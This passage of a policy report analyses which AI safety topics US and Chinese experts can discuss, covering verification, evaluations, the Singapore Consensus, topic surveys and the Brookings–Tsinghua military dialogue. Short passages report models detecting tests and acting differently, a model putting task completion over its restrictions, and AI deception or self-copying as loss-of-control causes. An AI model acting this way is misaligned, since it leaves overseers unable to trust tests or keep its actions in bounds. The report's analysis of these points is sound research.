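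They then rated four technical areas: verification, evaluation, protocols, and infrastructure. Protocols here are written procedures and best practices, such as a framework for managing risk or a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure means the computers and software that safety researchers use.

| Area | Advances AI worldwide | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage |
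|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols rank highest because writing them mostly means organizing what everyone already knows. Verification also ranks well because it checks a claim that somebody has already made. Confirming that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset requires only a yes or a no, whereas finding out what data the developer used is an open-ended investigation that may reveal something unexpected. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members could fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution,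 so each country knew in advance how much the others could see.

Infrastructure is riskier because it has so many uses. A computing cluster shared for safety research can also train a dangerous model. Evaluations are riskier because evaluators try to get a model's best performance, and the methods they use may improve the model. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some of their models.

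These ratings are judgments, and none is higher than moderate. Bucknall and colleagues say they did not examine the benefits of cooperating in each area and that rivals need not avoid the riskier ones. All 22 authors worked at Western institutions, so the ratings may miss things that would worry a Chinese official.

The comparison is also somewhat uneven. The low ratings for verification and protocols apply only if partners avoid the sensitive parts. The ratings for evaluations include sensitive parts that partners could also avoid, such as tests for weapons knowledge and hacking. The paper mentions tests for false or biased answers as a safer choice. An exchange limited to such tests would probably deserve a rating about as low as verification's.

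Protocols have a different weakness. Those that only record what everyone already knows may achieve little, as with the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary, while more consequential ones give the people writing them reasons to favor their own side. Bucknall and colleagues note that both governments and companies have used international standards to do this. In July 2026, Pan Jianfeng of the Chinese security company 360 Group called for a unified international system of benchmarks and mutual recognition, according to Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI global*. Whoever wrote those benchmarks would help decide whose models passed.

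### One test in four layers

The two works differ most on evaluations. Suppose, for example, that American and Chinese experts want to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. They might discuss the rules for when to test, the general method, the test questions or the results.

Evaluation rules set out when a developer must test a model, for example before release or after a major update, and what happens if the model does badly. Both screens would let the experts discuss these rules, since IAPS lists governance frameworks for evaluations as a lower-risk topic and Bucknall and colleagues would count such rules as protocols. Chinese authorities must approve AI models before release, but no Chinese law requires developers to test whether a model could help make chemical or biological weapons, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*.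 Chan (2026) explains in *China is scared of AI, but not in the way US and* that China's rules are mostly aimed at political and social risks. A Chinese expert could ask why weapons risks should come first, and an American could ask what it would take for China to add tests for them.

In an uplift study, a common method, researchers give two groups the same task, let only one use the model, and compare their results. Describing this design doesn't help anyone make a weapon. The discussion becomes dangerous when experts turn to elicitation, meaning how to get the best possible performance out of the model. IAPS keeps the technical details of all offensive tests off its list. Bucknall and colleagues are more permissive and see little risk in general work on making tests reliable, such as checking whether a model saw the questions in training. However, they consider elicitation techniques sensitive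 because a rival could use them directly.

The questions are dangerous to share under both screens. A good question about a failed virus experiment shows which steps are difficult, and the answer shows how to get past them. Bucknall and colleagues rated evaluations as moderately likely to expose secrets because of this sort of specialist knowledge. Sharing questions can also ruin the test, because a developer could train a model on them.

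Evaluation results don't show how to build a model, but they do show how capable it is. Under the IAPS screen, sharing an unpublished result is about the clearest case of unintended disclosure, unless the government wanted its rival to know. The other screen handles results less well, because its third risk is about strategic technology other than AI, so a bare score might pass. Bucknall and colleagues would be more concerned about how the two sides got the score, since a joint test may require one side to let the other use its model.

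An organizer could therefore put the rules on the agenda with few worries, and the outline of the method with some care. The questions should not be shared, and any result can be shared only with a government's permission.

### Verification before an agreement

Researchers can work out how to verify an agreement before governments have made it. A method for proving how much computing power a developer used to train a model would work whether the agreement set a high limit, a low limit or only a duty to report. Governments also have little reason to negotiate a limit they could not check. In 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War discussed how to detect nuclear tests, though their governments had not yet agreed to ban any.

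It also helps if rivals develop verification tools together from the start, because a government is unlikely to trust a tool that its rival built alone. Bucknall and colleagues think joint development would make both sides more willing to use the result. They cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when American and Soviet teams measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites. The two governments had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting the size of such explosions, but they did not ratify it until 1990.

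Verification is still not a neutral subject, because a reliable way to measure computing power would make limiting it more practical. Chinese participants may see that before the Americans mention it. The Straits Times reported that Beijing has objected to measures that could keep it from catching up in AI.

Some verification methods also expose secrets, most plainly inspections of data centers. Inspectors who come to count chips will also see the owner's equipment and security measures, and the count itself would reveal to Washington how well its export controls work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reported that many of the ideal technical tools did not yet exist, but that physical inspections and other kinds of access could often take their place. This could make an earlier agreement possible, but the first methods available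 would be among the most intrusive.

Devices built into AI chips could report how the chips are used, but designing these devices might require detailed knowledge of the chips. Bucknall and colleagues mention proposals for devices that would work with any chip design. They also point out that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification, might reveal properties that the system's owner did not know about. This is a distant worry because existing methods are far too weak for large language models.

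Other ideas would reveal much less. Researchers from both countries could work on watermarks that identify AI-generated images and text without discussing how anyone trains a model. They could also work on cryptographic proofs, which might let a developer show that an audit's results are accurate without handing over the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies more than 20 verification mechanisms and treats confidentiality as covering state secrets and personal data as well as companies' intellectual property. Its list of unsolved research problems would make a reasonable agenda for a Track II meeting.

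Until such proofs work, governments could rely on a legal promise of confidentiality. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites an IAEA rule under which the agency must take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" it learns. Inspectors would have to keep this promise after seeing the secrets, so a government could rely on it only as far as it trusted them.

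Rivals will also worry that a partner who helped write the verification software could hide a backdoor in it and then pretend to comply. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in public and paying people who find flaws. A dispute in July 2026 shows how much suspicion such a project would face. Anthropic had acknowledged putting tracking code into Claude Code, its programming tool, to catch people copying its models. A Chinese government database then warned of a backdoor in the tool, the state newspaper Global Times reported. American officials would probably scrutinize verification software from China just as closely.

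### The Singapore agendas

In April 2025, Singapore brought Chinese and Western researchers together to agree on technical priorities. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part. Three of the four founders of IDAIS (Bengio, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang) helped plan the meeting, as did Xue Lan of Tsinghua. The meeting produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and researchers from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, all in their individual capacities. The *Consensus* sets out research problems and excludes policy, so contributors did not have to agree on what either government should do.

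Much of the text from the Singapore meeting relies on the idea of "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers would want to share even with competitors. The contributors compared this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but exchange safety information because a crash hurts both. They included some verification mechanisms, risk management standards, and risk evaluations in these areas. They cited Bucknall's work for the idea, and several people contributed to both texts, so the Singapore meeting does not independently confirm what Bucknall and colleagues found.

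On dangerous capabilities, the contributors suggested that a country might want to tell others when it finds that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, so that everyone can respond. The result is usually the most sensitive part of a test, but in that case it is the part most worth sharing. They thought that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could still be sensitive, which is close to the limit set by the two earlier screens.

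They also described a way to test a model without exposing much. In a double-blind evaluation, the evaluator cannot see the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it behaves, and the developer cannot see the questions. In a biology test, this would protect both the model and the dangerous questions, though anyone who saw the score would still learn something about the model's abilities. The contributors thought such systems were possible but said much of the engineering remained to be done.

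The group met again on 18–19 May 2026, this time with people from 13 countries. Employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whereas the Chinese contributors in 2025 came from universities, research institutes and Concordia AI. The new priorities include hardware that would let companies or even states prove they are keeping commitments without exposing proprietary information. Neither year's contributor list names a US federal agency as anyone's employer, so the document is little evidence of what Washington would accept.

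One of the 2026 priorities, models' ability to recognize tests, would suit a Track II meeting particularly well. Some models can now tell when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, found so much test awareness in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it did not consider its own tests reliable evidence of how well the model's behavior matched its developer's intentions. Developers in both countries need a solution, and without mentioning pathogens they can still discuss the problem. It also falls under the evasive capabilities that IAPS considered safer to discuss.

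The 2026 meeting also produced a companion report with ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and ensuring that people can interrupt it. The report draws on input from AI developers and on rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union. Bucknall and colleagues rated this kind of shared protocol as least risky, and companies can use it without waiting for their governments.

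### From a shared agenda to a joint test

Agreeing on research priorities is much easier than testing a model together. The joint tests that Bucknall and colleagues cite were run by the American and British AI safety institutes and by members of an international network of such institutes. China has had trouble offering an equivalent partner. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that, as of June 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association did not appear to be set up to test advanced models itself. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which does test models, might be a better partner.

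University researchers have fewer difficulties collaborating. Since 2017, American researchers have written AI safety papers with Chinese co-authors more often than with those from any other foreign country, according to Bucknall and colleagues' data. Most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

Researchers can do some testing without a foreign partner. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reported that Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, had published an independent assessment of version 4.1 of DeepSeek's model. Fangcun found large improvements in safety, but also cases where the model prioritized finishing a task over following restrictions. When a developer lets anyone download a model, foreign researchers can repeat such a test without asking permission. Chinese researchers cannot do this with the leading American models, whose developers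 keep the parameters private. A joint test with full access would therefore require larger concessions from American companies than from Chinese ones.

American companies also have a reason to refuse. On 8 September 2026 three US government agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of using the output of American models to build their own, a practice called distillation. The Straits Times reported that China called the accusation groundless. If the accusation is true, Chinese firms have learned far more from American models over the internet than they could from a few days of talks on testing methods. But a company that believes its rivals are copying its model is unlikely to give them closer access to it for a safety test.

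## Two attempts to measure which topics can work

The IAPS list and Bucknall's ratings are judgments about which exchanges would leak secrets. They don't show whether the two countries want to discuss the same things. Two other studies attempt to measure that, one by comparing what governments and companies in both countries have written about AI, and the other by polling people with experience of US–China talks.

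### Forty-four documents

*Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for subjects on which American and Chinese approaches to AI already overlap. In April 2024 the researchers collected 44 documents from government bodies and companies in the two countries, which they read in the original languages.

The researchers went through each document line by line and assigned passages to categories adapted from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies. Some categories describe risks, such as unreliable systems, and others describe ways of governing AI, such as outside audits. The researchers then graded the overlap between the two countries in each category as strong, moderate or weak. This is fairer than MIRI's method of picking quotations because researchers have to look for each subject on both sides.

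Among the risks, Siddiqui and colleagues found strong or moderate overlap on reliability and on algorithmic transparency, which is roughly whether people can find out how a system works. Among the ways of governing AI, they found strong or moderate overlap on consulting a wide range of interested groups and on AI's role in enhancing safety. They rated the overlap on external auditing as moderate.

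They graded the overlap on privacy as weak but did not explain why. This is a little surprising, since China has had a national law on personal data since 2021 and privacy is a common complaint about technology companies in the United States. Perhaps the American documents had less to refer to because Congress has never passed a comparable law. Privacy would probably be a difficult topic anyway, because many American officials worry about Beijing obtaining Americans' data.

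Two countries can write about the same risk without having much reason to meet about it. If an American bank uses an opaque algorithm to refuse a loan, nobody in China is worse off. Regulators could still discuss how to make banks explain their decisions, and IAPS includes lessons from national regulation on its list. But a count of shared concerns doesn't show whether both sides stand to lose from a risk, which was the first of the four questions for organizers.

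The same eight researchers had written the Oxford recommendations, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, published in January 2025. Besides dividing subjects between official and Track II talks, they suggested that governments and companies discuss technical standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, such as red teaming. They also wanted industry groups to work with Chinese companies on content provenance, meaning ways to show where an image or text came from.

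Before making these recommendations, the researchers set aside topics they thought too sensitive or too closely tied to existing disputes. A topic could therefore be missing because the documents didn't overlap on it or because the researchers considered it too contentious. Organizers using the results should distinguish between these reasons, because a good summit may make a topic less sensitive without creating common ground on it.

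### How far to trust the grades

Siddiqui and colleagues did not use a formal measure of inter-coder reliability, which shows how often two people put the same passage in the same category. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance agreement. If two coders agree on 80 percent of passages and chance alone would produce 50 percent, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Without such a figure, readers can't tell whether another team would have given the same grades. This matters most where categories overlap, as when a sentence about a system that fails under attack could go under reliability, robustness or security.

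The sample also contained about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones. A subject has more chances to come up in a larger collection, so its absence from the American documents is weaker evidence than its absence from the Chinese ones.

Another difficulty is that AI developers' published policies may be a better guide to where government policy is heading in the United States than in China. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, observes that technology executives often dominate AI policy debates in the United States, whereas in China academics have more say and business leaders are less able to shape public debate.

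The comparison's most serious limit is its age. On 20 January 2025, the day the Oxford recommendations came out, Donald Trump rescinded Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The researchers had already finished their work, so some of the American positions in the comparison may have lapsed before anyone could use it to plan a meeting.

Chinese policy changed too. The Communist Party's leaders called for oversight of AI safety in July 2024, three months after the researchers gathered their documents. China's main AI standards body published its first safety framework later that year and a second version in September 2025. The second version has more on loss of control and catastrophic risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment. A new comparison might show that China moved towards the Biden administration's concerns while Washington was dropping some of them.

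### Thirteen raters

In a more recent poll, published in September 2026, Jay Kimmel asked more directly what official talks could achieve. He polled seven former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China under Obama, Trump and Biden, and six people who worked on Track II talks or AI safety. He found the officials among his own professional contacts, and the second group through contacts and referrals.

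Each person rated 12 possible topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value. Feasibility meant the chance that a government dialogue could make meaningful progress on the topic, given the many ways such dialogues fail. Value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

When Kimmel combined the two ratings, four topics led:

- the risk that current or near-future models will help someone create chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats
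- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- renewed discussion of nuclear risk

Kimmel thinks the first three topics did well because experts can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests generally align. But the three topics overlap. The case of a terrorist using a model to design a pathogen belongs under all of them, so a rater worried about that one case could have rated all three highly. The high ratings may therefore reflect one popular concern rather than three.

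The former officials rated only two topics above 50 percent for feasibility. One was nuclear risk, on which the governments had already reached an understanding in 2024. The other was using new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse. Kimmel adds that the software topic might benefit from a statement of principles but would require close cooperation.

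Only nuclear risk appears on both lists, so the officials gave the other three leading topics no better than an even chance. Those three ranked high because raters thought them valuable, because the Track II group was more hopeful, or both. The poll is therefore not evidence that official talks on biological weapons are likely to succeed.

The Track II group rated nearly every topic as more feasible than the officials did, and considered the topics more urgent, though both groups broadly agreed that cooperation was valuable. The officials may have given lower ratings because they had sat through talks that turned into exchanges of grievances or collapsed over something unrelated. Kimmel, a former diplomat, clearly has some sympathy with them. The Track II group may also be self-selected, since people who expect dialogue to fail are unlikely to spend years organizing it. And the officials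 may be too pessimistic about AI in particular, because most of the talks they remember were about other things.

None of the seven officials had negotiated for China, but the views of researchers at Tsinghua University provide a partial check. After Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, the researchers discussed what the two governments could usefully talk about. They saw some consensus on basic principles for AI in defense but expected more from other subjects, including the social problems AI creates and the use of AI against crime and terrorism. Using AI to catch terrorists differs from Kimmel's third topic, keeping terrorists from using AI, though the two sound similar. It may also involve surveillance that many Americans would refuse to help with.

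The poll isn't an independent check on the earlier study either, because Kimmel took some of his topics from Siddiqui and colleagues and others from news coverage of the planned dialogue. Raters could not choose a subject missing from his list. Both works measure what people have written or what they expect, and neither compares its ranking with the results of past talks.

### How arithmetic changes the ranking

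A ranking that combines feasibility and value depends on how the pollster combines them. The scores below are invented and have nothing to do with Kimmel's results. Suppose seven people rate three topics, and these are the averages:

| Topic (invented scores) | Feasibility | Value | Feasibility × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying limits on computing power | 2.4 | 5.0 | 12.0 |
| Rules for testing models | 3.4 | 3.4 | 11.6 |
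| A shared glossary | 4.6 | 2.0 | 9.2 |

Multiplying the scores ranks verification first. If the organizer instead excludes topics that score below 3 for feasibility and ranks the rest by value, verification drops out and testing rules rank first. Multiplying suits someone who can accept several failures for one important success, while setting a minimum suits someone who expects a failed first meeting to prevent a second, as Kimmel does when he advises governments to start with the most tractable subjects.

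Multiplying the scores also makes the ranking depend on how the feasibility scale is numbered. The lowest possible score is 1, so a topic that every rater considers hopeless still gets some credit for feasibility. An organizer could correct this by treating 1 as no chance and 5 as certainty, which turns 2.4 into 35 percent, 3.4 into 60 percent and 4.6 into 90 percent. Multiplying these by value gives 1.75 for verification, 2.04 for testing rules and 1.80 for the glossary. Verification falls from first to last, even though the raters' answers are the same.

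The conversion also affects what "above 50 percent" means. If 1 stands for no chance, a topic passes 50 percent with an average score above 3. If the pollster divides the score by 5, it passes with an average above 2.5. Kimmel's text does not specify a conversion, so the threshold that the officials' two favorites passed could have been either 3 or 2.5.

With so few raters, one person can change the order of the topics. When one of seven raters changes a score by two points, the average moves by about 0.3. In the invented example, one person who lowered verification's feasibility score from 4 to 2 would bring its average down to 2.1 and its product to about 10.5, behind testing rules. With six raters, the average would move slightly more. The finding that officials are generally pessimistic is more reliable than the order of the topics because the pessimism appears across nearly the whole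 list, but the difference between Kimmel's second topic and his fifth is too uncertain to make much of.

### Safety, security and control

Both methods assume that people who use the same word mean roughly the same thing. But in talks between Chinese and English speakers, the most important words often mean different things to each side.

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Sheehan writes "safety/security" when he can't tell which is meant. He explains that for years Chinese leaders called for AI that was "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and the context suggested they meant national security and sovereign control over the technology rather than accidents. In 2022 Chinese regulators began requiring *anquan* evaluations of algorithms to stop politically sensitive content and content that infringed on citizens' economic or social rights. A Chinese official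 and an American official could therefore agree that every model needs a safety evaluation before release but have completely different tests in mind.

Siddiqui and colleagues avoided some of this trouble by reading the Chinese originals. But if the categories separate safety from security, a coder who comes across *anquan* still has to choose one, and that choice can create or remove an overlap.

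Sheehan's attempt to interpret a single phrase shows how hard the choice can be. The official English version of the Party's July 2024 decision calls for oversight systems "to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The phrase comes directly after a line about cybersecurity, in a subsection on public security that also covers disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity. The decision covers AI-generated content in another section. From this placement, Sheehan concluded that the leaders meant large threats to the public.

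The Party's next publications were less clear. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while an article in the *People's Daily* called for research into safety technology for large models. Sheehan could not tell which risks the leaders had in mind even after reading the whole decision, and a delegate who hears *anquan* once, through an interpreter, has much less to go on.

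Translators can also change the emphasis. The Chinese and English texts of *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*, Xi's 2026 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, differ in several places. *Anquan* is translated as "secure", "security" or "safety and security", depending on the sentence. The old formula about safe, reliable and controllable AI becomes "safe, secure and controllable". The translation drops "reliable", although reliability is one of the risks on which Siddiqui and colleagues found the two countries closest. In the same sentence, Xi said in Chinese that China gives equal weight to development and *anquan*, but in the English version China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". An American who read only the English would think that Xi had put safety first.

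The word "security" can also let delegates raise a topic that organizers meant to exclude. Under the heading of making AI secure and controllable, Xi called for early warning, emergency response and human control, all of which an American delegation could discuss. Under the same heading, he objected to "overstretching the national security concept". He named no country, but he presumably meant, at least partly, American restrictions on technology. If organizers took "AI security" from this speech as a neutral agenda item, a Chinese delegate could reasonably use it to raise export controls.

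"Controllable" (*kekong*) is no more precise. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted in DigiChina's *Forum* that it may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She was more interested in another word from the speech, *shikong*, or loss of control, which she took to mean AI systems going wrong. This was Xi's first known use of the word about AI specifically. But she found it unclear whether China's leaders were worried about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. An essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before had suggested a broader idea of human control that included preserving people's judgment and power in a world full of AI.

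Readers could also miss the new word altogether. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI* (2026), the English account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes Xi's call to keep AI "always under human control" but omits the sentence about loss of control. The ministry may have cut it just to shorten the speech. But a researcher who coded this account instead of the full text would have recorded the familiar idea and missed the one that Arcesati thought was new.

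Some critics think the disagreement is about more than vocabulary. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the Chinese state's view of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Its main example is a set of standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025. The regulator had been preparing them since at least February 2024, so the Chinese companies that signed a safety pledge that December knew what the regulator wanted. This is a good reason not to treat a Chinese safety pledge and an American one as the same promise. The two states could still agree on particular dangers, since a regulator that wants a model to refuse questions about political protest may also want it to refuse questions about nerve gas.

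Britain added to the confusion in February 2025 by renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a change that is hard to explain in Chinese, which uses one word for both "safety" and "security". The American and Chinese governments now disagree on what to call the subject. The Straits Times reported that after the September 2026 summit, the White House wrote of "super intelligence" and claimed that the leaders had agreed to use the term, while the Chinese foreign ministry announced an AI dialogue.

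Organizers can reduce the confusion by asking about specific cases instead of definitions. "Should a developer delay a model that can explain how to culture a dangerous virus?" is harder to misunderstand than "Should AI be safe?" The disadvantage is that participants who could agree on a general statement about safety may find that they disagree about the specific case, but it is better to find this out in a Track II meeting than after the two countries' leaders have announced an agreement.

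### The 2015 cyber agreement

Kimmel's example of an agreement that sounded good but could not be enforced comes from Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2015. Hacking was then one of the worst disputes between the two countries. Earlier that month Obama called the alleged Chinese theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

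According to *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, by Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, the two presidents agreed that each country would reply promptly to the other's requests for information and help in dealing with malicious cyber activity, and would refrain from certain kinds of theft. Officials were to meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had answered the other's requests.

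Both governments promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets and other intellectual property by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The condition about intent left room for ordinary espionage, which both governments practice and neither was going to give up.

Suppose Chinese hackers copied the designs of an American aircraft engine. China would have broken its promise if they meant to give the designs to a Chinese manufacturer, but not if they wanted to know how well an American fighter performed. The intrusion would look the same in both cases, and the files might serve both purposes. American investigators could perhaps show who took the designs, but to prove a violation they would also have to show why. If the hackers did not work for the government, the investigators would also have to show that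 officials had knowingly supported them.

Kimmel says the agreement was short-lived because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. Obama did not seem to rely on it much even at the time. When he announced a "common understanding" with Xi, he also threatened sanctions against Chinese hackers who continued (Spetalnick and Martina, 2015, *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*). The duty to answer requests was more modest but much easier to check, because each government knew what it had asked for and when the answer came.

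AI talks could easily repeat the mistake. Both countries say they oppose "malicious use", but somebody has to decide whether a use was malicious. The incident channel has a similar gap. The Straits Times reported that Stephen Wu, an investor, told AFP that an important question was whether the text would define an "incident" at all. If officials define one by its effects, such as an AI agent entering a hospital's network without permission, one government can warn the other without first settling whether anyone intended it.

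## Military AI: the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

An AI agent that enters a hospital's network causes a serious incident. A drone that shoots down a foreign aircraft because of a software error causes a more dangerous one, and many organizers of AI safety talks would rather not discuss it. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have discussed such cases since October 2019, in a Track II dialogue on AI and national security. They had held 14 rounds by February 2026, mostly in third countries and, during the pandemic, online. (Counts of 12 leave out the two latest meetings.)

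### Starting with targets

Chris Meserole, then at Brookings, helped start the dialogue. In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a panel discussion among participants from both countries, he recalled that around 2018 people in Washington and Beijing were talking about an AI arms race while the two sides hardly communicated about the technology. He feared that each country would build up its forces in response to the other and that they could end up in a conflict neither wanted. After a forum in Beijing in July 2019, Brookings proposed a dialogue to Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS. The teams met in Beijing three months later.

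The conveners kept the first three rounds confidential for more than a year. Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, then described what the teams had discussed. John Allen, a retired Marine general, was president of Brookings at the time. He listed four subjects in this order:

1. Off-limits targets: whether countries should keep AI-enabled weapons away from certain targets or regions.
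2. Proportionality and human oversight: how countries could avoid escalating a clash by accident.
3. Off-limits data: what data armies may use to train such weapons, and whether countries should promise not to corrupt each other's data. Corrupted data could make a weapon mistake civilians for soldiers.
4. International norms: what the two countries should do to build rules for everyone.

None of these questions required participants to describe weapons their countries were building. The questions also presupposed that both armies would use AI. Fu thought states would not agree on a total ban and called militarization "all but inevitable", so the teams looked for limits in existing international law. They agreed that AI-enabled weapons should follow the principles of distinction (attack only military targets) and proportionality (do not cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military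 gain). They also agreed that such weapons need appropriate human oversight and that the talks should continue. The Chinese team proposed grading weapons on a five-level scale from semi-automated to fully automated, but Allen did not list it among the points both teams affirmed.

### Rehearsing an accident

Before the early rounds, each team sent the other memos on set subjects. Meserole thought the most useful ones dealt with failure modes, the ways AI systems go wrong. A country that believes its rival is ignorant of these dangers may expect the rival to field unsafe weapons quickly, and may cut corners to keep up. The memos weakened that excuse for cutting corners, because each team could see that the other knew about the dangers. But the experts who wrote the memos did not buy weapons for either army, so the memos could not show what the buyers would do.

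The teams also worked through imagined crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who wrote many of them, told the Brookings panel that she wanted to get people away from their scripts. The early scenarios were short hypotheticals, such as an AI-enabled conventional weapon firing by accident. The first batch included nuclear use, and the participants proved willing to discuss it. Schneider wrote her scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had made the mistake. When the teams later met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side and tried to keep an AI error from escalating a conventional war.

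The two teams took turns writing the scenarios, so each could see what the other feared most. But leaving the country unnamed also makes the exercise easier than real life. A government whose pilot had just died would not know whether the death was an accident, but the players do because the scenario's author has told them.

A game from another set of talks dealt with this difficulty. Two Americans described it to DefenseScoop shortly before the unofficial meeting in Thailand in May 2024. They were Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior official who did not want to be named. In the game, an algorithm's mistake causes a weapon belonging to "Green-Land" or "Blue-Land" to hit the other country's plane and kill the pilot. The players soon realized that nobody would believe the algorithm was at fault unless the country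 responsible could show how carefully it had tested the weapon.

According to the unnamed American official, the game persuaded Chinese participants, who had preferred to discuss broad principles, that they would have to go into detail. The Chinese participants might describe it differently, but the official's account fits what the group did next. After working on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, it turned to standards for testing. The draft also covered investigations after an accident. Neither country would let the other's investigators lead an inquiry into its armed forces, so the group looked for ways a government could assure its rival that it had found the cause and would not use the weapon again until it had fixed the problem.

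The American team hoped to finalize these standards in Thailand. It met Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to meet them again afterwards. The group planned to discuss generative AI and chemical and biological weapons next, including their use by terrorists.

Both sets of talks moved from weapons towards non-state misuse, and both relied on scenarios and definitions. The Thailand group apparently got further with practical rules. However, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams have published definitions that anyone can check, while DefenseScoop's account of the draft standards comes from two Americans who spoke before the meeting took place. DefenseScoop did not name the organizers, and the two series may have shared participants, so it would be unwise to count them as two independent successes.

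### Two glossaries

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams found early on that they lacked precise terms. Dong Ting of CISS, who joined their terminology group in 2023, said the group's work gave the experts something useful to do when other discussions had become difficult. Xiao Qian, also of CISS, mentioned an encouraging precedent, the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council published in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions.

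The AI experts chose a quicker method. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that they compared the definitions their own governments' agencies had published, instead of trying to agree on one definition for each term. They began in Munich in February 2024 with six terms, including autonomous weapons, lethality and human-machine interaction.

In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the American experts use a Defense Department definition of an autonomous weapon. Once activated, such a weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it.

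CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) quotes a Chinese government paper that divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least five features: it is lethal, no human controls it at any point in its mission, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of the circumstances, and it learns in ways people cannot predict. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous as long as people can intervene at any time.

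Suppose an army has a drone that finds and attacks tanks unaided, but its operator can call it back. It is autonomous under the American definition but not unacceptable under the Chinese one, because somebody can stop it. If the two governments agreed to ban autonomous weapons, an American official might think the ban covered this drone while a Chinese official thought it didn't. The Chinese category of unacceptable weapons is also so narrow that few armies would want to build anything in it, since a weapon nobody can stop endangers its owner.

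The Chinese wording is stricter on "meaningful human control". The American experts require proper testing and training, and operators who make informed, conscious decisions and know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful. CISS notes that the phrase is a scholars' term, not official military language, and takes it to mean that people confirm the weapon's actions at critical points, including just before a strike. A ship's automatic anti-missile gun would arguably pass the American test if a well-trained crew had switched it on, but it would fail the Chinese test if it fired before anyone could confirm the target.

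Even requiring human confirmation may achieve little. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua replied to Sisson that the human role in many systems amounts to formal approval, with little real chance to intervene.

### From weapons to loss of control

The dialogue's subject has changed since 2019. At the 12th round, in Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms for AI risks and each defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American experts mention a system's ability to deceive people or copy itself as possible causes of loss of control. They define an existential risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20 percent of the world's population, or make half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment unusable. Many AI researchers reserve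 the phrase for extinction or something close to it, so this term could also cause confusion.

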